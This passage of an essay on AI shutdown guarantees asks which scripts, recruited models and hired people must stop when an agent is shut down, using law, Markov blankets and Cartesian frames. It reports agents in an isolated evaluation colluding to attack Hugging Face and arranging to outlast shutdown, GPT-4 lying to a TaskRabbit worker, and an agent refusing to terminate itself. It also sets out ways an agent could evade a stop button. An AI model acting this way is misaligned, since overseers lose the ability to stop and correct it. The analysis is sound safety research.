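| 2. Low stock | Places the same order, but only if the storeroom holds fewer than 500 filters | The order fails |
| 3. Comparison | If stock is low, gets prices from five suppliers and orders from the cheapest | It buys from one of the other four |
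| 4. Language model | Sends the stock level, the prices and recent emails to a language model and carries out its decision | The model may find a new supplier |

By the rough definition used so far, an agent chooses its actions for their expected effects. Version 1 makes no choice. Version 2 reacts to the stock level but has only one possible response. Version 3 compares options, though only by finding the lowest of five prices. Version 4 passes the decision to a system that can consider the effects of each order. Most people would probably say the script becomes a subagent at version 3 or version 4, and a formal test of agency might place the line more exactly.

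Armstrong's best idea for a definition, in *The subagent problem is really hard*, was that subagents are "reactive intelligences with planning abilities". Version 2 reacts without planning, and only version 4 clearly does both. Armstrong saw that an AI could get round this definition by programming its subagents not to react in the way it specified. The purchasing agent could easily do that by writing fifty copies of version 1, each ordering 200 filters. It would have all 10,000 on order by morning without creating anything that plans or reacts.

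So a script that is too simple to be an agent should still have to stop if it carries on the work that the principal wanted to end. But not every script the agent wrote has to stop. Suppose it also wrote one that cancels any order over budget and another that emails the suppliers a weekly stock report. If the head of purchasing pressed the button because the agent was overpaying, stopping the budget script would make the overpaying worse, and stopping the stock report could wait until the next day. If the agent had instead been giving suppliers too much information, the report would be the first thing to stop. Although the agent wrote both scripts and they are about equally simple, which of them must stop depends on why somebody pressed the button. That reason is hard to write into a definition in advance.

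The differences between the four versions matter more for how to stop the script. A call to one supplier would end the orders from versions 1 and 2, but version 3 would require calls to all five. Version 2 can also partly undo a human correction, though nothing in its code refers to humans or corrections. If the head of purchasing returns 300 surplus filters that evening and the stock falls from 700 to 400, the script will buy 200 more. Version 4 is the hardest to block, because the language model may find a supplier that nobody thought to call, but it is also the only version that can act on a message. If one of the recent emails says that the company has shut down its purchasing agent and wants no more filters, the model may well order nothing.

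Anyone deciding whether to leave a script running would want to know everything it could do. Each night, version 3 either orders from one of the five suppliers or orders nothing, so it has six possible results. Nobody could list everything version 4 might do. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a legal commentary on AI agents that hire people, makes a similar distinction between fixed scripts and agents built on generative models. A generative agent can issue an instruction that the person who deployed it never wrote or reviewed and could not have predicted.

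It may also be unclear whether the agent created the script. Suppose a clerk wrote it to order 50 filters a night, and the agent later changed only the 50 to 200. Stopping the script would leave the buildings short of filters, but leaving it alone would continue the agent's overbuying. It would be sensible to change the number back, but a rule about stopping created agents would not require that.

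### Creating an agent and recruiting one

In Version 4, the purchasing agent wrote a script that runs every night and relies on a language model, which the agent didn't write, for judgement. The model would do nothing about filters unless the script called it. The agent created the script but recruited the model, since a recruit is something that already existed and usually has other work to do.

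The verb "construct" in the 2015 requirement seems to exclude recruits. But a commenter on Armstrong's post said that "agent" and "actor" are roles rather than identities. On that view, prompting a model creates a subagent the way electing a member creates a club treasurer. If the club dissolves, the member stops being treasurer. A guarantee could likewise require only that recruits stop working for the agent.

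How much there is to stop depends on the job. If the purchasing agent asks a model what 10,000 air filters normally cost, the model answers within seconds and nothing is left to stop. With a larger question, the model may still be researching when somebody presses the button. A standing instruction, such as "email this supplier every morning and ask for 2% off until it agrees", can outlast the agent by months. To end it, somebody has to find it, and it could be in a scheduler, the model's long-term memory or an open conversation.

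A recruit may also have its own principal. Suppose a cleaning company that works in the same buildings has an AI agent that buys its supplies. The purchasing agent asks the cleaning company's agent to add 500 filters to its next order, and it agrees in return for part of the bulk discount. The head of purchasing can withdraw the request but has no right to shut down the cleaning company's agent, which would be badly designed if it let strangers shut it down.

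Andon Labs, a startup that has AI agents run small businesses as an experiment, set one called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference held by *Fortune* magazine. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that a member of the magazine's staff asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and that Vendo refused. The refusal isn't clear evidence of resistance to shutdown, because the staff were trying Vendo out as customers, and an agent that any customer could switch off would be of little use to its owner.

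Builders of agent systems already use "sub-agent" to describe an agent's role. According to Lichtenberg, each of Andon Labs's businesses has a lead agent, with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. They would be sub-agents in this sense whether the lead agent or Andon Labs launched them. This usage suits a shutdown guarantee well if somebody has recorded which agent directs which, but it is much less helpful when agents recruit one another without permission.

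### The July 2026 incident

That happened on a large scale in July 2026. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on tens of thousands of AI agents and meant them to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of these then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and found that these agents made errors, so the details are less certain than the main findings. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, calls the episode a warning shot and says that such agents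 can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

OpenAI had launched these agents separately, so under a definition based on creation, none was a subagent of another. Yet they gave one another a lot of work. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

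The coordinator had taken over a project from another agent, which had the same task but less budget left and handed over its findings so the work could continue. The coordinator was a successor in the ordinary sense, although the first agent hadn't created it. A shutdown guarantee that covered the first agent and everything it had created would have left the coordinator running.

A definition based on adopted goals would cover many more of the agents. OpenAI lists adopting goals from other agents among four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to the incident, and says that some agents put their own tasks aside to work on whatever might help the group. But the agents passed goals in every direction, and under this definition two agents that adopt each other's goals are each other's subagents. If stopping an agent also stops its subagents, an order to either would stop both, and an order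 to any member of a well-connected group could stop the whole group. That would have helped in July, but in a market it would mean that stopping a purchasing agent also stops a supplier's sales bot if the two had agreed to help each other.

The group is also hard to treat as one large agent. OpenAI says it is not perfectly coherent and that its agents get in one another's way. One agent complained that others had ignored its requests to pause.

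OpenAI lets some agents delegate to each other through a collaboration tool when they share a task. A company could reasonably define subagents as whatever an agent delegates to through such a tool, because the tool can keep a record. That definition would have missed the important cooperation in July, when agents with different tasks were communicating outside the approved channels.

The end of the attack shows how hard it is to predict how stopping some agents will affect the rest. On 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Activity then fell sharply, but it is unclear how much of the decline came from losing the coordinators, because many ordinary participants stopped at the same moment and the attack had produced little that the agents wanted. Some agents had arranged for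 information to reach the others after they themselves stopped running. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, but OpenAI says agents were still intruding on its internal networks until 19 July.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how the law arranges for people to halt machines and other systems, warns that an activity stopped at one point may continue elsewhere. Perez also notes that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. A company can block an agent's access without knowing who created the agent or gave it the task. This makes blocking attractive when those facts are unclear, but blocking protects only the company that does it.

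OpenAI didn't need to work out which agents were whose subagents either, because it was in charge of all of them and could end the whole evaluation. If 700 different companies had each owned one agent, no single principal would have had the authority to stop them all. The head of purchasing would also lack that authority if the purchasing agent had recruited other firms' agents. The guarantee could then cover stopping the purchasing agent, withdrawing its requests, and telling the other firms, but those firms would decide whether to stop their own agents.

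### AI agents that hire people

Hired humans differ from scripts and other AI models because nobody owns them. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes the best-known early case of an AI recruiting a person, in a test by the Alignment Research Center. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it was a person with a vision impairment. A researcher had to carry out the model's actions on the site.

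By 2026, AI agents could hire people without a researcher's help. RentAHuman opened in February and had 130 applicants waiting after the first night, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. By December, it had more than 787,000 profiles. A customer sets the task and the proof required, and can let an AI agent choose the worker. The site's slogan, "Give your AI a body", presents the worker as equipment. If workers were equipment, a courier would be a tool like the script and should stop when the agent does.

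Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks that RentAHuman listed publicly on one day in February. Ninety-nine were posted through channels meant for software, though a person may have been directing some of these. Together, the tasks offered 12,049 places for workers, an average of about 40 each, so one listing can recruit many people. The site's data labelled 300 of the posters as human, including all 99 that had used the software channels. A worker therefore had no reliable way to tell whether an AI agent had posted the task, or whether that agent was still running.

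Other agents hire people for longer. Luna, the AI agent that runs Andon Labs's shop in San Francisco, used gig workers to build the shop and full-time employees to run it, according to the trade news site blooloop. Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

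A script would have put the eggs in the oven, but a person can refuse an instruction. People also have rights and usually other work. But a person can also decide that an errand is worth finishing after the agent has stopped, so the ability to judge instructions is not a reason to leave people out of a guarantee altogether.

### Employees and independent contractors

The law already distinguishes employees from independent contractors. Under the American *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency*, an employee is roughly an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the agent does the work. An independent contractor agrees to produce a result and decides how to produce it. The property company can tell a driver it employs to turn round at any point. If it hires an outside courier instead, it can cancel the delivery, perhaps for a fee, but it can't control how the courier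 works.

A guarantee based on this contrast, which required employees to stop but let contractors finish their agreed work, would exempt many of the people an AI agent can hire online. Taskrabbit's terms for its delivery platform call the people who do the work "independent business owners". Under the company's global terms, Taskrabbit is not their employer, and the client is responsible for deciding on the task and approving the worker.

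Courts can look past what the paperwork calls someone, though. In *Uber BV v Aslam*, the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company tightly controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. JURIST notes that an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026, and that France's highest court reversed its own position in July 2025 after Uber changed its app. A shutdown guarantee that followed these rulings might stop a courier in London but let one in Amsterdam continue the same errand.

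Requiring only employees to stop could also give an agent a reason to supervise people less. JURIST argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee. An agent that gained from continuing could therefore keep its helpers out of the guarantee by giving them vague instructions. Telling the courier "Get the company filters however you like" makes the courier look more like a contractor, and it also makes the errand harder for anyone else to trace or call off.

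### Free choices and causes

Another legal idea might exempt hired people more generally. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that a free, deliberate and informed human act normally breaks the causal connection between an earlier act and the harm that follows. In their example, someone sets bracken alight by throwing a lit cigarette into it. If a breeze spreads the fire to the forest, that person caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to go out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it.

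The guarantee can still apply to filters the courier buys, because the courier took the job from the purchasing agent, whereas the stranger with the petrol was not acting together with the person who threw the cigarette. Hart and Honoré also allow that one person can be responsible for what another freely does, for instance by offering a reason to do it, and payment is such a reason. If hiring somebody always broke the connection, an agent could escape any guarantee by paying people.

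The condition that the act be informed is more useful. Suppose a courier with a company card hears that the company has called off the purchase and keeps buying anyway. The courier has made a free and informed choice, and is no longer doing the agent's work in any sense that a guarantee about the agent should cover. A courier who hasn't heard is still carrying out the agent's plan. The principal can send that courier a message, after which any further buying is the courier's own choice. Cancelling the card is better, because it stops the buying in both cases.

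Knowledge matters in criminal law too. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that when a user directs an AI agent that in turn directs hired people, a worker's liability probably depends on what the worker knew. This rests on the principle of innocent agency, under which somebody who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime counts as having committed it. Krook notes that an AI agent can't have criminal intent, so if the worker knew nothing and the user asked for something legal, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

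An agent can keep people uninformed by dividing up the work. JURIST describes a hypothetical agent that has a person's movements watched by giving several strangers one harmless-looking errand each, so that only the agent and its user know the full plan. Because the strangers make no informed choice about the surveillance, under Hart and Honoré's test their choices don't break its connection to the agent, even if they took the errands freely. It would be odd for a shutdown guarantee to leave the strangers out just because they are human. Each would also need to hear that the errand was cancelled, since none of them could tell all the others.

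### The instruction, the payment and the contract

A shutdown guarantee can't ensure that a person stops, so it should specify what would end instead. The usual options are the agent's instruction to the worker, the payment and the contract, and ending one doesn't necessarily end the others.

Krook quotes a RentAHuman listing from February 2026 in which an AI agent asked for someone to meet its user, David, at the door of a Barcelona club at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. If David had shut the agent down at 19:00, the worker would probably have turned up anyway, because nobody had withdrawn the instruction. Cancelling only the payment would have been worse, because a worker who didn't know would have brought the Pepsi without being paid.

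Freezing all of an agent's spending at shutdown can also harm the people it hired. According to blooloop, Luna found painters online, gave them instructions by phone, and paid them after they had finished. If somebody had shut Luna down before it paid, a spending freeze would have left the painters unpaid. RentAHuman holds the money in escrow until the customer approves proof of the work, which protects the worker only if somebody else can give that approval once the agent has stopped. Escrow also gives a worker who hasn't heard about the shutdown a good reason to finish. A sensible guarantee would allow payment for completed work and block payment for work that nobody has started.

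As JURIST points out, an AI agent has no legal identity, so a hired worker's contract must be with the agent's developer, the company that owns the account, or the platform. Whichever it is will still exist after the agent shuts down and can notify the worker that the contract is cancelled. But the records may not show whom to notify. Of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar examined, 50 were cancelled, so cancellation is routine. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no place as filled, because a customer can close a listing whatever the workers have done. A principal therefore cannot conclude that nobody is still working just because every listing is closed.

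Andon Labs's shop is a rare example of some of these connections continuing while others stopped. The company itself employs the shop's staff, with guaranteed pay. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes a visit in June by two doctors who tried to buy something while the agent, Luna, was offline. The employee on site couldn't accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised it. The employee's contract and wages continued, but the agent's instructions and selling stopped. When Luna later recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, so even then the contract didn't depend on the agent.

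That is close to what a shutdown should achieve, though it happened by accident and the customers had to exchange emails for about two weeks to get two mugs. It worked because Luna had to be involved in each sale. An employee with a standing instruction to restock the shelves could have kept restocking without Luna.

To stop the courier collecting the sample batch, the company could withdraw the instruction by phone, pay for the time already spent, and leave any wider contract with the courier's firm in place. A phone call might not be enough if the courier had been told to ignore everyone at the office, since that would include the head of purchasing. Cancelling the company card would end most of the buying, but a determined courier could still pay for the filters and bill the company.

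## The edge of an agent that is part of its environment

The courier, the script and the negotiating model look separate from the purchasing agent because we naturally picture the agent as one program on one server. The same laws of physics apply to that server's processor, memory chips, network card and cable as to the supplier's computers at the other end of the cable. A complete physical description of all these machines would give the state of every component, but it would not show which components belong to the agent.

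An operating system gives each process its own area of memory and normally keeps other processes out. A guarantee can use this boundary to define what ends within a second of the button press. But engineers drew the boundary to stop a fault in one program from crashing another, and it doesn't match what most people mean by the agent. It leaves out the file in which the purchasing agent keeps its notes. If the agent is a small program that calls a language model on a provider's hardware, the boundary also leaves out the model, which decides what to buy.

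### The player and the game

Much of the theory of agents takes the boundary between an agent and its environment as given. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with Alexei, who plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Nothing in the game can alter Alexei's brain, so he never has to think about himself. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the standard mathematical model of such a player. At each step, AIXI sends the environment an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. AIXI assigns a probability to every environment that a computer could simulate and chooses actions with a high expected reward.

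Shutdown is simple in this model, because the agent has stopped when its actions stop. AIXI can't leave a copy of itself behind either, though it could still build weaker agents. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and AIXI considers only environments that a computer could run, so none of them can contain a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the real environment does contain another AIXI, it is not among the environments the first AIXI considers, and the usual theorems about the first AIXI's performance no longer apply.

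The other character in *Embedded Agency* is Emmy, an embedded agent, who is part of the environment she acts on. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can think about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Suppose two robots run Emmy's code and have had the same experiences so far. Whether the first Emmy controls both robots or only her own depends on where she draws the boundary around "yourself". The purchasing agent and its two copies are in the same position, at least until they start talking to different suppliers.

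Anyone who models an embedded agent mathematically must still choose where the agent ends and the rest of its environment begins. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) represents an agent by picking out parts of a single environment as its inputs, internal state and outputs. The paper shows that the size of the internal state limits what the agent can remember and compute. The purchasing agent is tiny compared with the market it buys from, so it can't keep a record of everything its actions have caused.

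### From embedded agents to shutdown

Three of Emmy's features cause difficulties for a shutdown guarantee: she is made of ordinary parts, she can alter herself, and she can build things as capable as she is. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent is made of ordinary parts, such as files, processes and hardware. Whatever does a job inside the agent could therefore do the same job outside it, given suitable equipment.
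2. The agent can alter itself, so it can move a job across any fixed line. At noon, its own code compares prices. By one o'clock, it has handed the comparison to a program on a rented server.
3. The agent can build or obtain things as capable as itself, so it can move every job across the line, including the job of deciding what to do next.
4. A procedure that stops everything inside a fixed line therefore doesn't ensure that any of these jobs will stop.
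5. So a guarantee must either keep the jobs from crossing the line or follow them when they do.

This argument fails for AIXI at the first step, because AIXI's environment can't do AIXI's job. It may also fail in part for real agents. The purchasing agent can't copy its own weights if it has no access to them, and few AI agents could train a replacement in an afternoon. But renting a model as capable as itself is enough for the third step, and the agent already did that for the negotiation.

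A sealed computing environment keeps jobs from crossing its boundary. Outside one, the shutdown guarantee has to cover jobs wherever they move, and a rule for this can't refer only to where a process runs or what it is made of, since both can change. A mathematical test for where one system ends and another begins would help, because an administrator could reapply it after each change. Researchers have proposed two tools that might provide such a test, one based on the information that passes between systems and the other on what each system can choose.

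### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside in a statistical sense. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside, and vice versa. If x stands for the inside, y for the outside and b for the blanket, the condition is:

p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) × p(y | b)

Suppose the storeroom is either low on filters or full, and a sensor reports its state correctly 90% of the time. The purchasing agent sees only the report. It places an order with probability 0.8 if the report is "low" and 0.2 if the report is "full". For somebody who doesn't know what the sensor reported, knowing the stock level helps predict whether the agent will order. The probability of an order is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if stock is low, and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 if the storeroom is full. But for somebody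 who knows the report, the probability is 0.8 for "low" and 0.2 for "full", regardless of the stock level. The report is therefore a Markov blanket between the storeroom and the agent's decision.

In a larger network of causes and effects, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects, known as co-parents. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, give the example of a burglar alarm that responds to movement. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause the movement, and a power surge can set off the alarm without any movement. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner when they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it hasn't sounded.

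The blanket of "movement" is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge does not affect whether anything moves, but it belongs in the blanket because it gives information about movement that the alarm alone does not. An owner who knows that the alarm went off has less reason to think that something moved after learning that there was a surge.

### Critch's boundaries

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, uses Markov blankets to define the boundary of a living system in the post *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Critch hopes such a definition will help with eight problems, including corrigibility. The post divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts. V, the "viscera", is the inside of the system. A, the active boundary, is whatever the inside mainly controls, such as the system's actions. P, the passive boundary, is whatever the environment mainly controls,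 such as its perceptions. E is everything else. For the purchasing agent, V could be the contents of its memory, A its outgoing emails and orders, and P its incoming emails.

Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures by how much. The inward leak, or infiltration, at one step is:

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

V′ and A′ are the inside and the active boundary one step later, and I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another once you know a third. The infiltration is zero if the environment can affect the agent's next state only through what the agent perceives. It would be above zero if, for example, the agent could also see the storeroom through a camera that the model left out. A matching formula measures the outward leak. Critch combines each leak over time, for instance by averaging, and calls the boundary perfect if both are zero. To count as a living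 system, the inside and its boundary must also make decisions that keep this arrangement going.

On this definition, a shutdown button can work in two ways. If it sends the purchasing agent a message and the agent then decides to stop, the message arrives through P and the boundary stays intact. If it makes the operating system kill the process, the agent's memory changes because of something in E that never passed through P, which is infiltration. Critch doesn't regard every crossing as a violation. Two single-celled organisms that open up to exchange DNA, for example, are each following their own way of making decisions. A killed process hasn't decided anything, but a principal will also want a button that can kill it, in case the agent ignores the message.

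Critch's measure could help classify some hard cases, such as the internal search that the purchasing agent moved to a rented server. If the server receives a list of plans and returns a ranking, a narrow boundary separates it from the agent, and it is reasonable to treat the search as a separate system. If the agent and the server continually read and write each other's memory, any boundary between them will leak heavily, and it makes more sense to treat them as one agent that has not fully shut down.

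The measure is less useful for the nightly script. Once the script is in the scheduler, it no longer depends on the agent's memory, so a boundary around the agent excludes the script. The script also doesn't maintain itself, so it isn't a separate living system. Both conclusions are correct, but the guarantee also has to cover separate systems that continue the agent's work.

Copies raise a further problem because they can act alike without exchanging any information. Critch discusses this in relation to functional decision theory, in which an agent reasons as though it were choosing the output of a function that other systems may also be running. Such an agent draws its boundary around everything that runs the same function, so the three buyers would count as one agent. Critch observes that this only moves the question from physical space to the space of possible algorithms, where someone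 still has to decide when two algorithms are the same.

### Too many blankets and too few

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used Markov blankets to define the boundary between any organism and its surroundings. They rely on the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes living things as minimising a quantity called free energy. Bruineberg and colleagues think the mathematics alone does not justify this use of Markov blankets. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. Pearl blankets are named after Judea Pearl, who introduced Markov blankets. The success of a model with a Pearl blanket is not evidence that a Friston blanket exists.

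They also object that nobody can find a blanket without first choosing what goes inside it. If we choose the alarm as the inside instead of the movement, the blanket becomes the surge, the movement, Gloria, John and the tinnitus, and the burglar and the cat are outside. Nothing in the network favours either choice. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that Friston made such a choice when he simulated a soup of interacting particles in which a blanket seemed to form by itself, rather like a cell membrane. He first labelled the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and then traced their blanket. He also counted the electrochemical forces between particles but ignored the mechanical ones, without explaining why.

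Co-parents cause a different difficulty. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spine make the leg kick. A command from the patient's brain can act on the same neurons, so the hammer and the command are co-parents. If the command is inside the patient, the doctor's hammer is part of the patient's blanket. Similarly, the purchasing agent and a clerk can both change how many filters are in the storeroom, so a model with the agent as the inside would make the clerk's decisions part of the agent's boundary. That does not mean the clerk should stop work when somebody presses the button.

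The blanket also depends on the modeller's choice of variables. In a simple model, the hammer acts directly on the neurons. A more detailed model would put the tendon and several nerve signals in between, which would move the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues object that if blankets can be placed wherever a system can be divided, there are "Markov blankets all the way down", and the boundaries no longer explain anything interesting.

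Even when the variables and the inside are fixed, there can be more than one blanket. *Using Markov Boundary Approach for Interpretable and Generalizable Feature Selection* (2023) notes that all the other variables together always form one. Statisticians therefore look for a blanket from which they can't remove any variable. This helps only after somebody has chosen the inside, and there are many ways to choose. If each of just ten components can be inside, outside or part of the blanket, there are 3^10 = 59,049 ways to label them.

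Other researchers have objected that blankets are too rare. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied some of the simplest systems to which the principle could apply and found that the blanket condition holds only for a very narrow range of parameters. According to *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022), a physical barrier is not enough to produce a blanket, because parts that never touch can still carry information about each other that the barrier's state doesn't account for.

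These complaints are compatible. Exact independence is rare for any given set of variables, but a modeller who is free to choose the variables and tolerate a small leak can find an edge almost anywhere. Critch's version avoids the first problem by allowing leaks, but anyone using it must say how large a leak is acceptable.

Defenders of blankets have replied in several ways. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, challenges the distinction between Pearl and Friston blankets. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, find the distinction helpful but see a continuum between useful tools and real edges. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that many of the criticisms apply only to static blankets, and develops blankets that can change as an object moves or exchanges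 matter with its surroundings. An AI agent would need something like this, since a provider may run successive steps of one conversation on different machines. The same paper reports that its field now accepts that the older theory covers only objects that interact weakly or sparsely with their environment, so the older theory does not cover a purchasing agent with email and a bank account.

For shutdown, the continuum is the most useful of these replies, because the property company needs only a workable edge for its purchasing agent, not a uniquely correct one. But the edge it draws depends on which variables the modeler chooses. If the model has no variable for the contents of the scheduler, calculating blankets or leaks won't reveal the nightly script.

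### A table of options

Another way to separate an agent from its environment is to distinguish the agent's options from the environment's possible states. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a Cartesian frame as a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of options open to the agent, E is the set of possible states of the environment, and · is a function that gives the outcome a · e for every option a and state e. A frame is a table with a row for each option and a column for each state.

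Suppose that there are only two buyers, the original purchasing agent and one copy. The original can buy 6,000 filters or wait, and the copy can buy 4,000 or wait. If the original is the agent and the copy is its environment, the frame shows how many filters the company gets:

| | Copy buys | Copy waits |
|---|---|---|
| Original buys | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Original waits | 4,000 | 0 |

The framework has two basic kinds of subagent. A multiplicative subagent is like one member of a team. The two buyers together have 2 × 2 = 4 options, one for each cell of the table. If we treat the copy's choice as part of the environment, only the original remains as the agent. This makes the original a multiplicative subagent of the pair, and the copy is one too.

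An additive subagent faces the same environment but has fewer options. If the original agent commits to waiting, the table loses its top row, and the agent in the remaining one-row table is an additive subagent of the original. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent, as they define the term, can be formed in two steps. The larger agent first gives up some options, and then some of its remaining choices move into the environment.

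Neither kind of subagent involves creating anything. The copy isn't a subagent of the original in this table, because the original's choice to buy or wait doesn't determine any part of what the copy does. We could get closer to the ordinary meaning by starting with the agent as it was in the morning, when it could still determine what both buyers would do, because the copy is a multiplicative subagent of that earlier agent. An agent that signs a contract it can't cancel also becomes an additive subagent of its earlier self, though we wouldn't ordinarily call it a created agent. This fits Armstrong's point that a binding purchase can have the same effect as an unstoppable helper.

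The office doesn't determine which frame to use. The same four outcomes fit at least four frames, and pressing a button that makes the original wait has a different result in each:

| Who the agent is | Options before the press | States of the environment before the press | Options after the original stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The copy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both buyers | 4 | 1 | 2 |
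| Neither buyer | 1 | 4 | 1 |

If shutting down means having no choice left, the agent has shut down in the first frame but not in the third, even though the same thing has happened in the office. In the last frame, the agent is a bystander with nothing to decide. The definition allows this because it doesn't require a frame's agent to have goals, beliefs or even moving parts, so the weather could be the agent and the company its environment.

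A frame also depends on how finely the outcomes are described. Suppose the company's records show only the original's own purchases. The top row of the first table would then read 6,000 and 6,000, and the bottom row 0 and 0. Because the two columns would be identical, Garrabrant and colleagues would treat them as one, and the copy would drop out of the frame. An auditor using these records could correctly report that the purchasing agent had stopped and that nothing else had affected the outcome.

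### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something is an agent depends on a reference frame. A frame in this sense is a set of commitments that an observer makes before measuring anything, not a table of options. They start from an account of agency in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these properties depends on a choice by the observer.

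They illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of what observes and acts, or just another object. Similarly, a boundary around a learning program could include its whole neural network and random number generator or only the network's last few layers, and this choice can change which behaviour counts as optimal. For the source of action, they point out that a causal test for agents can give different answers depending on which variables are chosen. For goals, they mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. It could be said to have the goal of setting the room to 20°, just as a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill, unless the observer has a principle for ruling out such goals.

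The version of the nightly script that orders only when stock is low changes its behaviour with the stock level, so it adapts if any change in output counts as adapting. But its rule never changes, so it doesn't adapt if only a change in the rule counts. Two observers who agree on how the script works could therefore still disagree about whether it is an agent.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that there is often more than one plausible choice, not that all choices are equally good. A boundary around half of the thermostat and half of a teapot, for example, would be useless for almost any purpose. Abel and colleagues present their argument as philosophical, leave a formal definition and proof to later work, and say it is unclear which principles for selecting a frame are defensible. One candidate principle, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's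 work, is to choose the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does.

A guarantee can still work if it depends on a frame. Speed also depends on a frame, but speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues offer no such rules for agency. Cartesian frames come closer. In all four frames for the two buyers, the company gets 4,000 filters if only the copy buys. The frames differ only in whether the agent or its environment bought them.

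A shutdown guarantee has to specify which frames count. If the agent only has to have shut down in at least one frame, the guarantee is met before anybody presses the button, because there is always a frame in which the agent is a bystander with one option. A guarantee that covers every frame is impossible to keep, because in some frames the supplier, the bank and the clerk are all parts of the agent and would have to shut down too.

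Whoever writes a shutdown guarantee should state the agent's boundary before anyone presses the button. Otherwise, a company whose agent had left a copy running could decide afterwards to count the copy as part of the environment. A promise to stop the purchasing agent "and every process running on its account" may be too narrow, but an outsider can at least check it and object to what it leaves out.

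Stating a frame doesn't make it a good one, and the frame that best predicts a system may not be the best for stopping it. The head of purchasing can predict the nightly script by treating it as a clock, with no options and no goal, but needs a frame that counts the script as part of the agent in order to stop the buying. The purpose of the shutdown is a reason to choose the second frame, and the search for a general science of agency doesn't provide that reason.

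The remaining difficulty is that an embedded agent can change the facts that the frame describes. The frame may be out of date within hours, so the guarantee also needs a rule for revising it. The agent may even make the frame out of date by reacting to its contents. *Embedded Agency* compares a model that is part of the world it describes to a map of a road still under construction, where the builders can see the map and are determined to prove it wrong. A purchasing agent that wanted to keep buying could read which processes the button will stop, then start its next helper as a different kind of process. For an agent with no such wish, keeping the frame up to date is ordinary maintenance.

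## Definitions of agency that could be applied to created systems

An administrator could examine each thing the purchasing agent made or hired and stop those that are agents themselves, instead of drawing a boundary around the purchasing agent. This requires a more exact definition of an agent than the one used so far.

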